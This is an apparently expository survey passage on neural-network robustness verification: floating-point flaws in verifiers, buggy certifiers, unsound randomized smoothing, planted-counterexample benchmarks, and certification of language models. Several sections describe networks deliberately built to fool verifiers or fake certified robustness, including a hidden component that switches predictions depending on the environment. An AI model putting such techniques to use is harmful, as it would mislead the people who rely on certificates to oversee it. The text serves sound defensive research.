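In the 32-bit format the same thing happens at 2²⁴. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and even the number of images processed together. Two computers can therefore get different scores from the same weights and image.

### Inputs that refute a complete verifier

In an ordinary network these differences are tiny, so they can overturn a certificate only if the worst-case margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed such cases for MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For each test image they took three steps:

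1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just certified it.
2. They used MIPVerify to find a point in the ball where the margin was close to its minimum.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that point and kept those that lowered the margin, until the network misclassified it or they gave up.

Researchers searched for adversarial examples near 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, using five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found one inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

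Normal photographs rarely lie so close to the limit. But Jia and Rinard proved that borderline images exist for every continuous network that classifies some input robustly and does not give all inputs the same class. An attacker who can choose the image, and not just perturb it, can search for a borderline image.

Looser bounds, such as CROWN's, give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still got a wrong result from it with a network they designed, in which the scores of two classes differed by only about 10⁻⁷. The error arose because CROWN had merged several layers into one for speed, and the merged layer rounds differently from the original layers.

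Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any amount. One remedy that works is to restrict the values of activations and weights. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple then removes any error smaller than s₀s₁/2.

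### Valid bounds that the deployed network breaks

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact value, but Szász and colleagues show that it may not contain the value the deployed network computes.

For example, a neuron might add 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. If the verifier adds them from left to right, every intermediate result is exact and it gets the interval [2, 2]. If the deployed program starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the 1s, it loses both 1s to rounding and outputs 0. A verifier that used the program's order would get [0, 4], which contains both results.

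If the deployed program always adds terms in one known order, a verifier can follow that order and get valid bounds. Szász and colleagues proved that if the order can vary freely, the verifier's interval misses a possible result for some sums and some choices of order. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard. CROWN, DeepPoly and related methods have the same problem, because on a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

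To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid a small component in an MNIST network. The component's output depends on the number format or the order of addition, and in some environments it changes nearly all of the network's predictions. Accuracy was 98.11% when the component was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. On a GPU, one version of the network had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

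They ran the verifiers on 100 test images. "Caught" means the verifier certified none of them. The last column shows an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors in the verifier.

| Verifier | Number format | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
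| β-CROWN, 64-bit | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

No verifier detected the problem in the number-format network or the hardest order network. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the medium network to luck, such as happening to use wider intervals or a different order of addition. The hardest network could misbehave, but it did not do so in any of the eight environments they tried.

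These networks were deliberately built to deceive verifiers. If a network's owner trained it in good faith, Jia and Rinard's results suggest that the risk is mostly limited to inputs with almost no margin. But a certificate from any of these tools could be worthless for a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect that one would have to assume a fixed environment and exactly reproduce its order of operations, precision and rounding.

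### A Lipschitz certifier and its verified replacement

Even a Lipschitz certifier, which is much simpler than a branch-and-bound verifier, can be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in a widely known 2021 certifier by Leino and colleagues.

The most damaging flaw was in the code that estimates how much a layer can stretch a vector. The code repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then divides the vector by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. When the weights are very small, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, and the estimate comes out too low.

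Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

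Another bug made the code skip every class whose score equalled the top score, when it should have compared the top class with every other class. If all scores were equal, the code certified the prediction at any radius, although the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. The third bug was a rounding error that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for extremely small weights.

Even without bugs, power iteration is an unsound way to estimate the stretch factor, because it approaches the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, the true factor is 2, but power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.581, then 1.955, then 1.997. Stopping at any point gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

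The replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the factor from above. It starts with M₀ = M, computes Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ, and after n steps takes the bound

‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the same matrix the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The program computes with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable it cuts them off at 16 decimal places, and it adds a bound on the resulting error. The results, with accuracies in percent, were:

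| Dataset | Standard | ℓ2 radius | Certified | Certified by the old code | Time for the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.1 | 0.25 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 19 hours |

The program computes the constants once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. The old code gives almost the same figures, so its flaws made little difference on networks that nobody had manipulated.

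The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which limits accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its proof also assumes a few standard facts about matrices, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Most importantly, the proof covers a network that computes with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues leave the difference between that network and its floating-point version to future work.

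### Randomized smoothing in finite precision

Rounding errors affect most certificates only slightly, but they can undermine randomized smoothing completely. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give an example with a single input x. Their base classifier returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x,  with a = 210/255,

and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. In floating-point arithmetic it holds for practically all noisy copies of a, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at a and class 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual procedure certifies a radius of at least 1.26 around a, although 0 is only 0.82 away.

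The equation works as a test because the last digits of the sum of a and random noise still depend on a. The proof of Cohen and colleagues relies on the noisy copies of two nearby points overlapping heavily, but after rounding, some values can come from only one of them. For σ = 1 and all but the darkest pixel values, Voráček and Hein found a neighbouring value, at most 2/255 away, that could have produced fewer than 99% of the original value's noisy results. If this applies to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that the neighbouring image could also have produced a whole noisy image is below 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

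Voráček and Hein used this effect to construct a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, grouped into two classes. Smoothing certified all 1,000 images at a radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could fake robustness on a known test set in this way, and compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory emissions tests.

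The paper also provides a repaired procedure that is sound in floating-point arithmetic and needs only a source of fair coin flips. For inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as 8-bit images, it takes essentially no extra time. On the ordinary classifiers tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the old, unsound procedure. The old procedure therefore seems to have done little harm so far, but there is no good reason to keep using it for images.

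### Networks with planted counterexamples

Ordinary bugs in a verifier are hard to detect on difficult problems because nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of vision transformers held. No tool found a counterexample, but the organisers later judged the result unsound and traced it to a problem with an external solver.

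In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers. To plant a counterexample for each of ten random inputs per network, they chose a point near the edge of the ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a very small margin. At the same time, they trained the network adversarially so that attacks would find no other counterexamples. Each new round of adversarial training tended to undo earlier ones, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They also added ten inputs per network without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

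A planted point was kept only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, found no counterexample in its ball. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. The planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary in the two networks where this distance was measured.

Three of the four verifiers they tested made false claims:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" up to ten false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small blocks of values. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the blocks never overlap. The developers have fixed the bug.
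- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 false properties of a tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false results, although neither could run on the transformers. Comparing the answers of several tools, a common check, can miss a bug that the tools share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong answers because they used the same faulty code.

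According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the 2025 competition's version of this benchmark was false. The 2026 version contained both true and false properties, and five tools each proved 14 of the 60. Its counterexamples were also no longer well hidden, since α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues give one count for each tool that combines incorrect results and missing counterexamples. The figures for the regular track were:

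| Tool | Count | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, 294 on 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers count penalties, which a tool could get for an invalid counterexample as well as for a false proof. Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexample files invalid, and its 661 penalties on safeNLP nearly match the 662 false properties there. The reason for NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP is less clear. It correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at least 58 of the penalties were for false ones. It may have declared those properties true, or found counterexamples that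 failed the organisers' check.

The counts of wrong answers can also be too low, since the organisers detect a false "holds" only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and returns "holds" when it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited 204 of them as proofs.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to check. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the ball of permitted inputs, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the original ball.

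In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and treated the output as follows:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid, and any tool that had answered "holds" received a penalty.
- If the output missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool received full points, but tools that had answered "holds" received no penalty.

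Two tools can earn full points for opposite answers to a borderline problem. The organisers' reference run makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on the software because, as they acknowledge, the run is itself a floating-point computation.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" answer normally comes with no such evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

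The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation in that case. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) states the version of Farkas' lemma behind these multipliers. Suppose the equations are A·x = 0 and every variable has a lower and an upper limit. If a list of multipliers w makes w·A·x negative for all x within the limits, the equations have no solution within those limits, because any solution would make w·A·x equal 0.

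The toy network from the earlier sections has f = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ and inputs between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5. In the case where both neurons are active, the equations are

x₁ + x₂ − y₁ = 0,  x₁ − x₂ − y₂ = 0.

With the multipliers (1, 1), the two equations add up to 2x₁ − (y₁ + y₂) = 0. But 2x₁ is at most 2 and y₁ + y₂ is at least 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. It does the same for the other leaves and confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

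The tree can also contain lemmas, which are proved limits on individual neurons for later steps to use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example in which two lemmas make splitting unnecessary, so the whole proof is a single node.

On the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. Results may be worse on larger problems. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, so proofs for even small networks may need a lot of memory. The method of Isac and colleagues works only for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

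With a checkable proof, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and recommends writing checkers in a functional programming language so that developers can prove them correct. Users must also trust that the equations describe the network correctly. The equations use exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker would accept a proof that the neuron adding 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ always outputs 2, although floating-point rounding can change the result.

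## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A correct certificate proves that the network returns the same class for every input in the ball. That class may still be wrong, and an attacker may use an input outside the ball, which the proof does not cover.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A program can compute a certificate from the weights, the input and the radius, without using the true class. A network that confidently misclassifies an image can therefore get a certificate for the wrong class. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true class at prediction time, and that no current method comes close to this.

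In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has a valid certificate for every image at every radius, because its prediction cannot change. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, its standard accuracy is 10%, and so is its certified accuracy at any radius. Cullen and colleagues use a noisy version of this example, a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of about 0.34 for every image.

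Researchers can detect such a classifier by measuring its certified accuracy, but this requires labels, which are available for a test set but not for the new inputs a deployed system receives.

### Can a certificate show that an input is safe?

Cullen and colleagues build their case against relying on certificates for security from this difference. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class does not change.
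2. Misclassified inputs and adversarial examples can have certificates too.
3. The user of a running system does not know the true class, or whether someone has altered the input.
4. Therefore a certificate alone does not show the user that the prediction is right or that the input is unaltered.

The linear classifier from the first section illustrates premise 2. Class c leads by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2, so at (0.5, 0.6) it leads by 0.5 and has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An attacker who lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2 reaches (0.3, 0.8), where c trails by 0.5. A user who receives this point gets a certificate for the wrong class, with the same radius of 0.1. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues note that no theory supports using the radius to detect them.

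This attacker, however, moved the input by twice the certified radius. If the network classifies the original input correctly and that prediction is certified at radius ε, an attacker who can move the input by at most ε cannot cause a misclassification. Cullen and colleagues concede that such an attacker cannot change the predicted class, but note that the class may already be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for this on a test set because it counts only correct predictions.

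A certificate can also be useful when the input may already have been altered. Suppose a user receives x′ and computes a certificate of radius ε around it. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the original x lies within ε of x′, so the network gives both the same class. The user still does not know whether that class is right, but does know that no attack has changed it. At (0.3, 0.8), a certificate of radius 0.1 supports this conclusion against an attacker limited to 0.1, but not against one who can move the input by 0.2.

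The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a certificate as a detector of errors or attacks. The guarantee still holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, but no verifier can check that an attacker will do so, because that depends on the attacker rather than the network.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them which regions contain no adversarial examples and so need not be searched. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction can hinder attackers who cannot see the weights, but the usual threat model assumes that attackers can see them, and such attackers can compute the certificates themselves.

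Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, so that certification becomes "security theater". This is their answer to the objection that partial protection is better than none. They call for studies of whether users really react this way but do not report any, so the warning is plausible but not established.

### Local certificates and global robustness

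A certificate is local, meaning that it covers only one input and its surroundings. Global robustness would require any two inputs at most ε apart to get the same class. No classifier that uses more than one class can achieve this over a continuous range of inputs, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

The usual definition therefore lets the classifier abstain. Any two inputs at most ε apart must get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A simple way to satisfy this definition is to abstain wherever there is no certificate of radius ε. If the classifier answers on two inputs within ε of each other, the certificate at one covers the other, so the answers agree. For the linear classifier with ε = 0.05, this means abstaining whenever the leading class is ahead by 0.25 or less.

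New inputs are easy to check with a Lipschitz-bounded network, because one constant holds for all inputs and the margin immediately shows whether to abstain. For an ordinary network, a verifier would have to run on every new input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a 2026 paper, instead looks for a way to verify global robustness directly.

If a classifier abstains on inputs whose certified radius is below ε, an attacker can try to make it abstain. An input with a certified radius just over ε gets an answer, but a small change can push it into the region where the classifier abstains. If the original input has a certified radius of 2ε, every point within ε of it has a radius of at least ε, so an attacker limited to changes of size ε cannot force an abstention. Even global robustness does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same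 label is globally robust.

### Certified accuracy as an estimate

A certificate for one photograph does not prove that the network is robust on another. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an input drawn at random from some distribution is both correctly classified and ε-robust. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates a lower bound on this probability, with sampling error.

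The network's certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. When MN-BaB certified 55 of 100 images for ResNet6-A, the margin was almost 10 points, so the share it could certify among all such images may be anywhere from 45% to 65%. This uncertainty comes only from generalizing to other images, since each of the 55 proofs is exact.

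That step also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the test set. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over well to other data, partly because of geographic and cultural biases in how people collect images. If a new camera produces darker pictures, a certificate for a darker picture is as valid as any other, but a much smaller share of the pictures may receive certificates.

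### Harmless changes outside the ball and harmful ones inside it

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms do not match how people judge the size of a change. Suppose the left half of a 32-by-32 colour image is black and the right half is white. Shifting the image one pixel to the right turns one white column black, which changes 96 values by the full brightness range. The ℓ∞ size of the change is therefore 1, about 32 times the common radius of 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is √96 ≈ 9.8, far larger than any certified radius in the earlier sections. No certificate at those radii covers the shift, even though most people would not notice it.

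A change inside the ball can also alter what the image shows. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be certified at that radius on images of two different classes. At 0.4, a radius that Tjeng and colleagues used for MNIST, the attacker can remove four fifths of the contrast between black and white. In the ℓ2 norm, a change of length 3 can turn nine black pixels white, which may be enough to turn a handwritten 5 into a 6 by closing its gap. A certificate of that radius for the 5 would then prove that the network classifies the 6 as a 5.

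A larger radius is not always better. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because a ball of that size might contain every other example in a dataset or none of them.

### Certificates for rotations and camera motion

One remedy is to describe the attacker's changes by what they do to the scene. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applies randomized smoothing to the parameters of a deformation instead of to pixel values. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, so the smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the image rotated by random angles.

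Suppose the random angles are spread evenly between −λ and λ, the top class has a share p_A of the vote, and the runner-up has p_B. If an attacker turns the image by ξ, the range of total angles moves by ξ, and only a share ξ/(2λ) of the new range lies outside the old one. The top class loses at most that share of the vote and the runner-up gains at most that share, so the prediction cannot change as long as

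ξ < λ·(p_A − p_B).

With λ = 20°, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the certificate covers rotations of up to 18° in either direction. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so high-resolution images do not cause the difficulty they cause when smoothing is used against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Using their method, DeformRS, Alfarra and colleagues certified 96.8% of MNIST images for all rotations up to 30° in either direction. For rotations up to 10°, they certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images. An earlier method had certified 21.8% of CIFAR-10 images for the same rotations. The two CIFAR-10 figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier method gives deterministic proofs, while a DeformRS certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

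The theorem also assumes that the attacker's rotation and the random one combine into a single rotation of the original image. A deployed system receives an image that is already rotated and must rotate it again. Each rotation recomputes the pixel values by interpolation, so two rotations produce a slightly different image than one, and the theorem does not cover the difference.

The method extends to scaling, shearing and combinations of these, which need up to six parameters. It can also let every pixel move separately, but that takes two parameters per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the certified changes may then be too small to see.

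When a camera moves, the change in its image depends on the three-dimensional scene. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a competition benchmark in which networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object from images projected from a dense three-dimensional scan. The benchmark's example radii are a movement of 0.01 millimetres along one axis and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. At a distance of five metres, that rotation moves the camera's line of sight by about 0.02 millimetres. A robot driving across a room would shake its camera far more.

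The encoding is one reason this is hard. The designers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range of movement, and the verifier must prove the property for every combination of values between these limits. A movement with one parameter becomes a box with 5,376 dimensions, and the camera could produce hardly any of the images in it. A proof for the whole box still holds for the real views, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

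Another benchmark models changes to the image with a learned generative network, placed in front of an MNIST classifier. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers and produces a sheared version of the image. The verifier checks every list within a given ball. A proof covers everything the generator can produce from that ball, but whether this matches the slant of real handwriting depends on how well the generator learned it.

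### A region of embeddings is not a set of paraphrases

The natural threat model for text is a change of wording that preserves the meaning. No norm describes this, and there is no list of all paraphrases of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to approximate such a set. One of its two datasets contains questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. The designers proceeded as follows:

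1. They generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rewrite whole sentences.
2. They used Sentence-BERT, a network that represents a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding, to turn each variant into a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. They drew the smallest box around the points for each sentence.
4. They asked whether a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right class at every point in the box.

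Verifiers can answer this question quickly, but it differs from the one that a chatbot's developer would ask.

The box contains many points that represent no paraphrase. If two variants had the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may be far from the embedding of any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners. *NLP Verification* (2024), which describes the method behind the benchmark, contrasts this with images, where every point in the space is a valid image. A counterexample in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

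The box can also be too small. If someone asks "Are you a robot?" in words that the designers' tools did not generate, the embedding may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box could even contain sentences that mean something else. *NLP Verification* calls this mismatch between regions of the space and the meanings of sentences the "embedding gap", and proposes boxes that follow the variants more closely than a ball would.

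The proof covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that produces the embeddings. It does establish that the classifier behaves consistently for every sentence whose embedding falls in the box, including sentences that nobody has written yet.

### Certification of language models by 2026

Checking a whole language model on every possible text is infeasible. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that can only query the model would have to try a number of inputs proportional to this total. Proofs therefore need a compact description of the allowed texts that a verifier can reason about as a whole.

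Gaussian smoothing does not carry over directly to text, because adding a random number to a token is meaningless. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) replaces the noise with ablation, which removes tokens at random. It aims to certify that a model's safety behaviour survives a limited change to the prompt.

Suppose the simplest form of ablation keeps 10 random tokens of a 100-token prompt in each copy and takes a majority vote over many copies. If an attacker replaces 5 tokens, about 58% of the copies contain none of them, so at most 42% of the votes can change. A verdict with more than 92% of the original vote keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces 20 tokens, only 9.5% of the copies are unaffected, and no certificate is possible. The model also has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens.

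Other methods certify small changes to token embeddings. Xie and Alanwar tested two character-level language models, a GRU (a type of recurrent network) and a Mamba model, on six text samples. They measured the certified radius for changes up to 1,024 characters before the prediction. With interval bounds, the GRU's radius was zero at distances of 128 characters or more. It was still 0.042 to 0.115 at 1,024 characters with zonotopes, symmetric flat-sided shapes that can tilt to track dependencies. The zonotope method took 135 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for interval bounds.

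The result did not hold for a word-level GRU with the same limit on the zonotope's complexity. The radius for a word 1,024 words away was at most a few hundred-thousandths of the radius for the adjacent word. With a limit eight times as high, it was at least a tenth of the adjacent word's radius on 76% of 49 documents.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports next-token certificates for the full GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using 50 text samples per radius. Computing how all 50,257 output scores respond to the input would take too long, so the method does this for a few scores and bounds the rest with an estimated Lipschitz constant multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks changed the predicted token for two samples that the method had certified, at radii of only 0.0005 and 0.001. A larger factor makes such failures less likely, but the result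 is not a proof as long as the constant is an estimate.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They obtained guarantees for individual layers instead. They examined sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which researchers use to translate a layer's activity into features that people can label. They computed a bound on how far such a translation can depart from what the layer computes when synonyms replace words in the input.

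GPT-2 showed large departures in every layer. Training one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to survive the changes in wording.

Ladner and Althoff represent the possible synonym substitutions for each word as the smallest convex set that contains the synonyms' embeddings. Passing this set through the whole model would give too loose a result, so at each layer they build a new set from the internal states they observed when running altered sentences. The guarantee for a layer therefore holds for every state in its set, but there is no proof that every combination of synonyms leads to a state in that set.

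They propose to close this gap by proving, for each block of the model, that its output set lies inside the input set of the next block. The proofs for the blocks would then combine into one for the whole model. So far the input sets are too small. In one GPT-2 layer, they would have to be about five times as large.

Replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in 21% of tests, so even a perfect verifier could not certify those predictions as stable. It is also unclear whether they should be stable, because a different word can legitimately make a different continuation more likely. For an image classifier, one can at least assume that a tiny change to the image leaves the right answer unchanged.

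Ladner and colleagues also list ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal by developers of NeuralSAT. According to its title, it is a step towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, with rules for passing them through each layer. If the rules are sound, the guarantee is deterministic and covers every point in the starting shape. The guarantee's practical value depends, as in safeNLP, on how well that shape matches the texts that matter.

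A more modest goal is to verify a small classifier that screens a large model's inputs. safeNLP's designers suggest using their networks this way, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) seeks formal guarantees for such guardrail classifiers. A guarantee of this kind would cover the classifier's decisions but not the large model's response to a prompt that gets through.

### Properties worth proving

Many of these difficulties disappear when the inputs are physical quantities and engineers can state in advance what a correct output looks like. Collins Aerospace proposed a competition benchmark of three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings. Maintenance crews could use these estimates to replace parts when they need replacing, instead of at fixed intervals. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has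 three kinds of property:

- Robustness properties limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of the readings are off by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity properties concern the direction in which the estimate moves when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- If-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

Sensors have known tolerances, so an engineer can interpret a box of sensor readings in a way that is not possible for a box of pixel values or sentence embeddings. The if-then properties require more than stability. A network that always returned the same number would pass every robustness test, but it could not satisfy two if-then properties that require estimates in non-overlapping ranges.

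The ACAS Xu properties also describe correct behaviour, for example by ruling out certain turn advice in some situations. They cover ranges of the five input variables instead of small balls around recorded flights, so there is no test set and no sampling error. The same is true of properties for some networks in computer systems. A learned database index predicts where a record is stored, and because the true position is known, a verifier can prove a limit on the prediction error for a whole range of keys.

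Networks that control a machine can have the strongest guarantees of this kind. In the cersyve benchmark, the verifier must prove two properties over the entire bounded state space of a control task, which has two to six variables. Every state the safety certificate accepts must satisfy the safety constraints, and the controller must never lead from an accepted state to an unaccepted one. Together, these properties mean that a system that starts in an accepted state stays safe.

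Such a proof still depends on a model of how the machine moves. In the lsnc benchmark of neural controllers, a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor drone replaces the equations of motion, because verifiers handle ReLUs more easily. A proof of stability then holds for this learned model. To apply it to the drone, an engineer would also need a bound on the difference between the model and the drone.
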